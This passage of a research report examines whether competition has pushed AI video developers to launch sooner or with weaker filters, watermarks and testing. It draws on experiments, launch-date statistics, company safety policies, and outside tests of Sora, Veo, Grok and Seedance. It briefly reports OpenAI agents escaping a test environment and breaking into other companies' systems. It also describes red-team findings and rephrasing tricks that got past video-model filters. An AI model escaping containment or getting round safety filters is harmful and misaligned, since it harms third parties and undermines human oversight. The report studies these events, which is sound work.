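Other recent models concern countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models only two identical players, which it lists as a limitation.

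### An experiment with a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online to play a racing game in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, players chose either a safe move, which took them one step forward, or an unsafe move, which took them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. A game lasted nine rounds on average, and the player who was ahead at the end won a prize.

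Each unsafe move also increased the chance that a winner would lose everything. For someone who always played unsafe, this chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People did not play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

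In unplanned analyses, the best predictor of an unsafe move was the opponent's previous move. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just played safe, being further ahead made an unsafe move less likely, but this result was barely statistically significant and disappeared when the analysis left out players' first moves. Being ahead did not have the same effect on players who had just made an unsafe move.

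Every version of the game had a rival and the same prize, so the experiment cannot show whether competition made people less careful. The players also risked only their own winnings. A developer whose product harms other people may be less careful than the players were, or more careful if its staff care about those people.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extended the game to more than two companies and had AI models play it. The models' strategies were more extreme than people's, so the models are a poor substitute for human players.

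### Scientists who fear being second

The best measurements of how racing affects real work come from biology, where scientists want to be the first to publish a protein's structure. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 discoveries of protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The archive records how well each structure fits the experimental data, which gives an objective measure of quality.

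Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would get from facts known before its discovery, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared promising structures, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th. The promising structures were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race between teams. Scientists finished the promising structures two and a half months (11%) sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

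Controlling for the proteins' size and complexity, since promising ones might be harder to work on, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map many proteins and who cared less about publishing first. The quality of these groups' work fell much less as structures became more promising. After subtracting this smaller decline, Hill and Stein attribute the remaining gap of 0.4 standard deviations to competition, and they consider this estimate cautious.

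A survey experiment had similar results. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly varied how likely a rival was. The biologists expected to finish in 11 months if they read that a rival was very likely, and in 17 months if they read that one was unlikely. Those who read that a rival was very likely also planned slightly fewer checks, and their score for care was 3.4% lower. Only about one in ten of the invited biologists completed the survey, and people may be reluctant to admit that they would skip checks. A larger survey found broadly similar effects in other fields.

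These scientists rushed even though losing was far from ruinous, so a race does not have to be winner-take-all for people to hurry. In an earlier study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6% less likely to publish.

Later teams repaired most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that the repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. For video, the study is good evidence that competition can shorten a project and make the result worse. It is less direct evidence about safety, because a poor protein structure mainly inconveniences other scientists, who can see its quality scores.

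### When competition rewards safety

Companies in most industries hurry to beat their competitors, yet many sell fairly safe products. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, explain why in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Customers pay more for a safer product or avoid a dangerous one. A company known for accidents loses business and may face lawsuits or stricter rules. Its employees and investors may also care about preventing harm for its own sake.

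Drug companies race too, but they must test their products extensively before regulators will approve them, and patients can sue. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI lacks most of these checks. Rivalry can still improve safety where customers bear the risk and can judge it, because developers can then compete on safety as they do on picture quality. A film studio that fears a copyright claim has reason to prefer a developer with licensed training data, and an advertiser may pay more for a tool that won't accidentally put a celebrity's face in a commercial.

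Askell and colleagues argue that customers, regulators and courts may not give companies enough reason to make AI safe. Customers and regulators find it hard to judge how safe a complicated AI system is, and its developer may not know either. Courts may struggle to link a widespread harm, such as people losing trust in what they see online, to one company, and a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

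The most serious problem for video is harm to people who are not customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of faulty car brakes, which can injure pedestrians as well as the car's owner. A driver shares that danger, but someone who buys a video tool to make a fake clip of a neighbour does not share the harm to the neighbour, and may prefer the tool with the weakest filters. Customers with harmless aims may also dislike filters that often block ordinary prompts.

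### How well the models fit video

In the best-known models of races, developers compete for one prize and risk one disaster. But AI video developers release several versions a year, and a developer that loses first place can win it back. The harms from AI video are also much smaller and more numerous, such as a fraudulent clip, a fake sex video or a copy of an artist's work, and none of these would put every developer out of business.

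This removes much of the reason for restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In the model, firms race when the shared danger is low, so we shouldn't expect video developers to slow down together voluntarily. A scandal could bring strict rules for the whole industry, which would give developers some common interest in avoiding one, but each would still gain from leaving prevention to the others.

It matters more how much of the harm a developer pays for itself. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster costs the winner everything. Suppose instead that it costs the winner only a fraction *k* of the prize, and costs the loser nothing. With two teams that know no capabilities, µ at 2 and *e* at 0.5, the balance between winning and safety changes to

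*s* = 2 − 0.5 ÷ *k*, within the limits of 0 and 1.

Both teams are still completely safe if the winner pays at least half the value of the prize. If it pays 40%, safety falls to 0.75, and if it pays 25%, neither team takes any precautions. The numbers are invented, but they show why liability could matter more than goodwill between rivals. A fine or lawsuit that a company can easily afford might change very little.

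Video companies are probably less hostile to each other than the teams in the race models. Runway earns money when its customers use Kling, and several companies can do well at once, which should reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. But more than a dozen developers sell similar products, which increases that pressure, and public rankings add to it by showing each developer how close the others are. Openness helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms can use it to hold each other back, but video developers have little reason to do that.

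The prediction about close followers applies fairly well to AI video. The top seven models were nearly tied on one leaderboard in October 2026, which puts most leading developers just behind a rival. They could try to catch up by shortening tests or by allowing content that a rival's filters block, such as clips of real people. The experiment suggests that others might then copy them. A developer with a large lead could more easily wait, but few video developers have kept such a lead for long.

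Askell and colleagues point out that companies have less reason to rush if being first brings little advantage. Sales figures for AI video models show no sign of a lasting advantage from selling first, so an informed developer should feel less pressure to launch a model before it is ready. But many managers may still believe that being first matters and act on that belief. When competition has no end point, companies also want to stay ahead, whatever they think about the value of having started early.

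Repeated releases give developers a chance to fix mistakes. OpenAI tightened Sora's rules within weeks of launching the app, and a company can add a filter much more cheaply than a biologist can repeat an experiment. These fixes protect people whom users have not yet targeted, but they don't help someone who appears in a fake clip that has already spread.

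## Whether rivals' launches have changed release dates

If rivalry makes developers release video models sooner, there should be evidence in their release dates or in what their staff have said. Several launches have come close together. Between 6 and 17 June 2024, Kuaishou began a trial of Kling, Luma released Dream Machine and Runway announced Gen-3 Alpha. That December, OpenAI opened Sora on the 9th and Google previewed Veo 2 on the 16th. Kling 3.0 and the first Chinese release of Seedance 2.0 both came out in February 2026, and Seedance 2.0 became more widely available in March. In October 2026, Vidu Q4 Preview and Kling 4.0 opened to everyone a week apart.

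These developers may have been responding to each other. But with so many launches, some would fall close together by luck.

### How many close launches to expect by chance

Suppose that *n* launches fall at random over *T* days. The chance that any given two are within *d* days of each other is 1 − (1 − *d*/*T*)², and there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of close pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2 × (1 − (1 − *d*/*T*)²)

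We have less room to pick convenient dates if we count only the first product each developer opened to all customers. Eleven developers opened one between May 2023 and August 2025, a period of 854 days. If the dates were random, each of the 55 possible pairs would have a 6.9% chance of being within 30 days of each other, so we would expect 3.8 close pairs. The two actual close pairs were Pika and Stability AI in December 2023, and Kling and Vidu in late July 2024.

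The table also covers eight well-known models that developers first showed in 2024: Sora, Vidu, Veo, Kling, Dream Machine, Gen-3 Alpha, Hailuo and Veo 2.

| Launches counted | Days apart, at most | Pairs expected by chance | Actual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 first products, 2023–2025 | 30 | 3.8 | 2 |
| 11 first products, 2023–2025 | 60 | 7.5 | 6 to 8 |
| 8 first showings, 2024 | 7 | 1.1 | 2 or 3 |
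| 8 first showings, 2024 | 14 | 2.1 | 3 |

The release dates of the first products were no more clustered than chance would produce. The dates of the first showings were slightly more clustered, but all the close pairs come from three launches in June 2024. Accounts differ on whether Kling's trial began on 6 or 10 June. If it was the 10th, all three launches fell within seven days, which would happen by chance in at most 6% of years with eight launches. If it was the 6th, the figure is 15%. June 2024 was therefore somewhat unusual, but the tightest cluster in several years of launches would look unusual even if the timing were random.

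Launches have since become more frequent. With twelve launches in a year, about five pairs would fall within two weeks of each other by chance, so the timing of the two Chinese launches in October 2026 could be a coincidence.

With only eleven launches, this test could easily miss a real effect. It also can't detect a race that makes everyone faster. If competition led every developer to launch three months early, the gaps between their launches would stay the same.

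### Other reasons for close dates

Some launches coincide because of annual events and holidays. Google previewed Veo at its annual developer conference in May 2024 and launched Veo 3 at the same event a year later. OpenAI released Sora during twelve working days of product announcements before Christmas. Kling 3.0 came out shortly before the Lunar New Year, and Vidu Q4 Preview came out the day after China's week-long National Day holiday.

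Developers may also finish at similar times because they learn from the same advance. The June 2024 cluster came four months after OpenAI previewed Sora. If the preview persuaded other companies to build or finish similar models, OpenAI did affect their release dates, but by showing them what was possible.

A developer can't train a competitive video model from scratch in the week after a rival's launch, so it can respond that quickly only with a model that is nearly ready. It can release that model sooner by cutting the last tests or opening it to a few customers first. Kuaishou gave its highest-paying annual subscribers early access to Kling 4.0 ten days before Vidu Q4 Preview came out, and opened it to everyone a week after. Kuaishou may have hurried because of Vidu, or it may have chosen the date months earlier. Telling which would require its internal plans or an earlier public date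 that it then changed.

### The models held back in 2022

Meta and Google announced their first video generation models six days apart in autumn 2022, partly because of an academic deadline. Meta's Make-A-Video and Google's Phenaki were both submitted to a machine-learning conference whose deadline was 28 September, the day before Meta's announcement.

Neither company then hurried to sell its model. Google's researchers had trained Imagen Video partly on a large collection of web images that contained explicit material and social stereotypes. They reported that filters caught much of the explicit and violent content but that stereotypes were harder to detect, and they withheld the model and its code until they could deal with these problems. Meta said it would keep testing Make-A-Video before any public release.

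Safety was probably not the only reason for the delay. The clips were silent and only a few seconds long, neither company had an obvious product to put them in, and both had more to lose from a scandal than a start-up did. But Google did not open Veo to all customers until April 2025, almost two years after Runway started selling a similar product, so Runway's launch can't have put Google under much immediate pressure.

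### Why Sora took ten months

OpenAI previewed Sora on 15 February 2024 and released it 298 days later. During that time, specialists in misinformation and bias tried to make it produce harmful clips, and a group of artists and filmmakers tested it for creative work.

In March, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal that Sora would come out that year, possibly within a few months. She also said that OpenAI would not release anything unless it was confident about the effect on elections. OpenAI released Sora five weeks after the US presidential election but never gave the election as the reason for the date.

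Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, explained the delay more fully on Reddit at the end of October. He wrote that the company still had to perfect the model, get impersonation and other safety matters right, and find more computing power. The version released in December was much faster than the one previewed, which suggests that OpenAI spent part of the delay reducing the computing power needed to generate clips. Even so, demand was so high that OpenAI had to stop accepting new accounts on the first day.

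On 26 November, some of the artists put a tool on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that let anyone use Sora through their access. They accused OpenAI of "art washing", or using unpaid artists to improve its image. OpenAI cut off access after three hours and replied that hundreds of artists had helped shape Sora and that taking part was voluntary.

Sora opened to customers 13 days later. The protest might have encouraged OpenAI to end its private testing, but a launch of that size takes more than two weeks to prepare, and Sora came out in the year Murati had promised. Rivals' launches don't explain the date well either, since four competing products had opened months earlier. Any pressure they put on OpenAI was not enough to overcome whatever was holding Sora back.

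### What rivals gained from the delay

Sora's delay let rivals serve people who had seen its clips and wanted to make their own. Luma let anyone make up to 30 clips free with Dream Machine. Sacra estimates that Runway's annual recurring revenue roughly tripled during 2024. Kling's annual recurring revenue reached about $100 million by March 2025, eight months after it opened. Some of this growth would have happened without the delay, since Runway was already growing and Kling was cheap and good. Sora's preview may also have helped rivals by showing customers what AI video could do.

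Rivals also had time to improve their models. Google's Veo 2 overtook Sora in one quality ranking 79 days after OpenAI released Sora. If OpenAI had released Sora in February 2024, it would have had a clear lead in quality for several months.

It is less clear that OpenAI would have made money from that lead. The February version was slower, and OpenAI closed Sora in 2026 largely because it wanted the chips for other products. An early release also did not guarantee rivals lasting success. By September 2026, Luma no longer offered Dream Machine to new customers and directed them to a different product.

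### Accounts of hurried testing

The best-known account of rivalry shortening safety tests concerns language models. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days for o3. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one tester called the change "reckless".

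This report is better evidence of cause than any comparison of dates, because the people involved gave competition as the reason. But many outlets repeated it, so their articles count as one piece of evidence. The sources were also anonymous, and testers may want more time than a product needs.

Less testing time doesn't always mean weaker tests. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the Financial Times report, describes a growing set of automated tests meant to keep up with more frequent releases, alongside slower work by experts. Automation could explain part of the reduction in time, but not why people told the newspaper that testing had become less thorough and lacked resources.

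Windows Central linked the report to an earlier complaint by Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). After leaving in 2024, Leike said safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". His complaint is about the company's priorities, which could favor products even without close rivals.

No comparable public account seems to exist for a video model. The reporting on Sora's closure describes arguments over chips and money, but no insider has said that OpenAI cut Sora's safety tests short because of Kling or Veo. Staff at Chinese developers may find it riskier to speak to reporters, so the lack of testimony is weak evidence that nobody hurried.

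### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some AI companies address competition in their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to change its own required safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stricter.

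Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. The conditions would prevent OpenAI from simply copying a careless rival, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met most of them. Two companies with similar clauses could also keep lowering their standards in turn if each believed it was still the safer one.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its internal safety group judges whether a launch has enough safeguards, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The conditions in the clause concern changes to the required level of safeguards, so they may not cover this more routine judgement.

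OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it still based its approach to the most serious risks on the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, after a new model came close to the critical threshold for hacking ability. The clause about rivals may therefore change.

Anthropic has gone further in tying its commitments to what others do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. It cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in an explanation quoted by Firstpost. An executive told TIME that it did not make sense to make promises alone "if competitors are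 blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what the company will do in three situations. The first two involve models that could, roughly speaking, take over AI research or greatly speed it up.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
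| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it says this situation has not yet arisen. In April, Anthropic (2026) also clarified that it can still pause for other reasons. The policy is good evidence that competition changed what one company was willing to promise, but weaker evidence about release dates, because nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the old promise would have delayed a model.

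None of these clauses would do much to slow a video launch. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks, and the company does not sell a video generation model. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not meet the definition of severe harm. Fake clips of politicians and private people therefore fall under OpenAI's ordinary usage rules, which the company can change without meeting the conditions about rivals.

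### Calls to slow down together

In 2026, AI companies and their staff began saying more openly that competition made it hard for any one company to slow down alone. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic proposed a coordinated pause or slowdown, because AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight.

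On 28 July, employees of several leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. The statement describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, according to the text in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. The signatories ask the US government to support international work on methods to control the pace. They wanted them ready for later use and did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

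These people know how their companies make decisions, so their account of the pressure deserves weight. It is also convenient for a company that would rather not slow down, because it puts the responsibility on rivals and governments.

OpenAI showed that a company can pause training on its own. On 21 July it revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also introduced monitoring that requires about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin's article. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* later supported joint action by the leading companies, along with government measures to encourage and monitor it.

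All of these calls concern the most capable general AI models. A video developer that delays a launch to improve its filters loses a few weeks of sales and perhaps a place in the rankings, much less than these companies fear losing. But it also has less reason to expect help, since neither the statement nor Anthropic's proposal calls for governments to coordinate video model releases.

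## What safeguards video products had at launch

A developer worried about its rivals can keep its release date and spend less time on filters, tests or labels. Those choices are easier to check from outside than its release plans, because customers, film studios and researchers can see what a new product lets people make.

### Seven launches compared

The table lists the safeguards each product had when customers first got it. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) and *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describe its safeguards, so its two products have the fullest entries. A dash marks a missing entry and does not mean that the product lacked the safeguard.

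| Product | Safety document | Outside testing | Real people | Copyright | AI marks | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen-3 Alpha (mid-2024) | — | — | — | — | C2PA metadata | Paying customers first |
| Kling (July 2024) | — | — | — | — | Visible mark on free clips | Waiting list during the June trial |
| Sora (December 2024) | System card | Testers in nine countries | Only some users could upload pictures of people | Ban on infringing clips; prompts naming living artists rewritten | C2PA metadata; visible mark by default | Adults on paid plans |
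| Veo 3 (May 2025) | Model card | — | — | — | Hidden SynthID mark; visible logo by June | US subscribers on Google's top plan |
| Grok Imagine (August 2025) | — | — | "Spicy" setting allowed partial nudity | — | — | Paying subscribers first |
| Sora 2 (September 2025) | System card | OpenAI's network of outside testers | No public figures; others only with consent | Owners had to opt out | C2PA metadata; moving visible mark | Invitation only |
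| Seedance 2.0 (February 2026) | — | — | Uploads of real people allowed, then stopped within days | — | — | China first |

C2PA is an industry standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a file. Google's SynthID hides a pattern in the picture itself. Annie Lab's *False* (2025), a fact-check of a fake Mexican news report, found both SynthID and a visible Veo logo in a clip that went viral in mid-June 2025.

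OpenAI spent part of Sora's ten-month delay on testing. Between September and December 2024, outside red teamers, who try to make a model break its rules, tested more than 15,000 clips. They found that some fictional settings weakened the filter against sexual content, and that harmless uploads could be edited into forbidden clips. OpenAI added protections against both. It also tested its filter for uploaded pictures of children. The filter caught 1,555 of 1,589 realistic pictures but wrongly flagged 323 of 1,050 cartoons and drawings.

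OpenAI weakened one of Sora's safeguards, the visible watermark, because artists with early access said it got in the way of their work. Paying users could download clips without the watermark, but the clips still carried metadata.

OpenAI published less about its testing of Sora 2. The Sora 2 system card omits the number of testers and the dates of their work, but it reports how the filters performed on thousands of prompts written to defeat them. Depending on the category, the filters blocked from 95.1% (violence) to 99.7% (self-harm) of unsafe clips and let through 94.6% to 99.1% of harmless ones.

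Even rates this high produce many errors at scale. Suppose users request a million clips a day, and one request in 1,000 is for sexual content that involves no real person. At the rates OpenAI measured for that category, the filter would miss about 40 of the 1,000 forbidden clips and block about 38,000 harmless ones. The 38,000 is probably too high, because harmless test prompts tend to resemble forbidden requests more than ordinary prompts do. But wrongly blocked requests give a company that wants satisfied customers a reason to loosen its filters, even if it has no rivals.

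### Sora 2's first three weeks

When OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, users could make clips of copyrighted characters unless the owner had told the company to block them. Mario and Pikachu soon appeared in the app's feed. Copyright owners normally expect to be asked for permission first. Two weeks before the launch, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had sued MiniMax over characters in clips from its Hailuo model.

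On 3 October, three days after launch, OpenAI said it would change its policy to give owners "more granular control" over their characters. The chairman of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the large Hollywood studios, criticised the company's approach on 6 October. A Japanese trade group whose members include Studio Ghibli later asked OpenAI to stop using their work.

The rule on public figures also did not stop users from making clips of dead celebrities, and relatives of Robin Williams, George Carlin and others asked OpenAI to act. In mid-October, OpenAI blocked clips of Martin Luther King Jr. and let the estates of other people opt out. A few days later, after users had made clips of the actor Bryan Cranston without permission, it promised stronger protection in a joint statement with him and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

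The watermark was a reliable signal for about a week. On 7 October, the news site 404 Media reported that programs for removing it had become common.

OpenAI could have set most of these rules before the launch, since they required a decision more than new research. Competition might explain why it didn't. Google had been selling AI video generation with sound for four months, and OpenAI was trying to take viewers from TikTok. But a new social app also needs familiar material for people to share, even if no other company has a similar model. No insider has publicly said which mattered more.

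OpenAI kept changing Sora's rules, tightening some and loosening others. At launch, it blocked most uploads of realistic people. By March 2026, it let users make video from uploaded pictures, with extra safeguards, according to Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards on likeness & teens*. OpenAI announced Sora's closure one day after it published a blog post on using Sora safely. Field (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, quotes Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights group Witness, complaining that things seem to change only for business reasons, not because of harm.

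### Hollywood and Seedance 2.0

ByteDance ran into the same two problems within days of releasing Seedance 2.0 in China in February 2026. A well-known Chinese video maker showed that the model could produce his voice from a photograph of his face. ByteDance withdrew that feature and stopped users from using real people as references.

The film industry objected to other clips, including a widely shared one of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. The Motion Picture Association accused ByteDance of large-scale infringement, and Disney sent it a legal demand to stop. ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards. In late February it paused the worldwide launch of its API indefinitely. RCTV's *AI Video Landscape 2026* links the pause to action by the Motion Picture Association.

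The restrictions remained after the brief pause ended. In May, AI Tools SME's *I Tested the 6 Best AI Video Models on Artlist* left Seedance 2.0 out of its comparison because the model still restricted videos with people in them. This is one blogger's experience on one resale site, and limits may have differed elsewhere.

ByteDance was able to watch the argument over Sora 2 four months earlier. Apparently it either did not learn from it or decided that a burst of attention was worth a dispute. Followers can learn from a pioneer's mistakes with safeguards only if they see them as mistakes.

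### Grok and pictures of real people

xAI gave Grok Imagine a "spicy" setting when it launched in August 2025, and a reporter for The Verge promptly got a topless clip of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. The larger scandal came at the end of the year and mostly involved still images. Users of X, which belongs to the same group as xAI, could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it.

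The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Some of the people shown were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

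Britain's online regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* reports that X limited image generation through the Grok account on its site to paying subscribers. Critics called this "monetizing abuse". On 14 January X announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*.

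That wording is some of the clearest evidence of what determines a developer's safeguards. X could block these images everywhere but did so only where the law required, and a rival's products did not affect that decision.

The restrictions also failed to block some sexual deepfakes. In June, Wired found dozens of them, depicting celebrities and an American politician, on Grok's website, along with public guides to getting round the filters, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The following month, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026).

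Regulators have been slower than X's engineers. In *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, CMS expected Ofcom to take a few months to reach even a provisional decision, and Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the case in October. Vergnolle wrote in December that the European Commission's investigation would show whether the EU could enforce the rules it already had. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* is about X's duties as a platform. Ofcom might find it harder to use this approach against a company that sold a similar tool without running a social network.

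### Tests of what the filters let through

Developers' own scores are hard to compare because each company picks its own prompts. Two outside groups ran tests in autumn 2025 that avoided this problem, though both tests were small.

In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) tested Sora 2 for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They took the 20 false claims that had spread most recently online, leaving out six about named officials, and asked for a video of each. If Sora refused, they rephrased the request up to twice. Sora produced videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them on the first try. The 16 included all five claims that came from Russian influence operations.

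With only 20 claims, the true rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 92%. That still looks very different from OpenAI's own figures of 95% or more, but the two tests measured different things. OpenAI's six categories include sexual content, extremism and forbidden political persuasion, and none covers false news in general. A filter can do well in all six and still let through a fake report about an airline. Rubinson and Chomnalez tested no other company's model, so their result can't show that Sora 2 was laxer than its rivals.

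*Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs* compares four products. Analysts at the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, entered the same 50 hateful or extremist prompts into each product between August and October 2025.

| Model | Prompts refused, out of 50 | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 30 | 60% |
| Veo 3 | 10 | 20% |
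| Hedra Character-3 | 2 | 4% |
| Sora (first version) | 0 | 0% |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Sora 2 was much stricter than OpenAI's older model, which customers could still use. But ADL had sent OpenAI some of its prompts earlier that year, and Sora 2 refused several of those, so the test somewhat overstates how strict Sora 2 is. It may recognise particular phrases but be worse at detecting new ones.

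OpenAI's later record on false claims does not suggest steady progress. In October 2026, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that the company's new image generator produced pictures supporting false claims about candidates in the US midterm elections in 80% of cases. The matching percentage is a coincidence, since the product and the claims were different.

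### Whether platforms keep the labels

Provenance marking helps viewers only if the mark stays with the video and someone shows it to them. People watch most clips on social media, where a platform may remove the metadata or never check for it.

The news site Indicator has twice tested whether platforms label AI-made content by posting AI-made pictures and videos on five of them. In the first audit, in October 2025, the platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts, or 33%. The second, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools in March 2026.

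| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

All of the platforms except Instagram had improved since October. Whether a clip was labelled depended on the tool that made it as well as the platform. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. It also reports that Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA metadata to what people made on its own AI site, although Meta sits on the committee that runs the standard.

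When Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three chatbots on Sora videos without watermarks, the chatbots failed to identify most of them as AI-generated. Gemini missed 78%, ChatGPT 92.5% and Grok 95%. OpenAI developed both ChatGPT and Sora, but evidently had not given ChatGPT access to its internal tools for tracing Sora videos.

### Entry order and other explanations

Early entrants were neither consistently more careful nor consistently less careful than late ones. The six developers in the table, in order of first sale, are Runway, Kuaishou, OpenAI, Google, ByteDance and xAI. OpenAI's launch of the first Sora was the most thoroughly documented, though OpenAI was the third to enter the market. The two most recent entrants, ByteDance and xAI, had some of the worst trouble. But Google, which had opened Veo to all customers only a few months before xAI launched Grok Imagine, marked its clips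 and allowed no "spicy" setting.

Google is the company most likely to have become less cautious because of competition. In 2022 it withheld Imagen Video partly for safety reasons. Three years later, it was selling a model that produced clips for 40 of ADL's 50 hateful prompts. We would expect this if competition from Runway and OpenAI had led Google to accept more risk. However, Google also had better filters and watermarks by then, and a company may accept some bad clips from a product that earns money but not from a research project. The two models also can't be compared directly, because no one ran the same test on both.

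Business models explain several differences more directly. OpenAI's social app benefited from famous characters, and its professional users wanted clips without watermarks. X makes money from people who post and react, and its owner, Elon Musk, called British moves against the service "any excuse for censorship". Synthesia's business customers would not want their training videos to appear next to sexual deepfakes.

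Publishing a model's weights may matter more than any of these. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, found that a small number of open-weight models had become the main tools for making realistic sexual deepfake videos. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computer can switch off the filters. Rivalry may encourage companies to give models away to win users from a leader, but academic habits and the wish to sell cloud computing also encourage it.

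Safeguards for marking AI-made content did become more alike. OpenAI, ElevenLabs, Nvidia and Apple are among the companies working with Google on SynthID (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). Meta and TikTok introduced detectors for such content in summer 2026, as European rules took effect (EBU, 2026). The timing suggests that companies were responding to the law more than copying each other.

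By 18 November, 103 organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Synthesia, had signed the developers' part of the EU's voluntary marking code. xAI, ByteDance, Kuaishou and Runway are not on the list published by the European Commission (2026), but they must still obey the law the code is based on if they sell in the EU. The companies have converged much less on what a clip may show than on marking, as the gap between Sora 2 and Veo 3 in ADL's test suggests.

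### The commercial cost of weak safeguards

Sales show little sign that customers punish careless developers. If they did, competition would lead to stronger safeguards. A stockbroker put Seedance's annualized revenue at about $1.7 billion in May 2026, three months after the dispute with Hollywood. Revenue might have been higher without the pause abroad, but drama producers in China had little reason to care about Disney's complaint.

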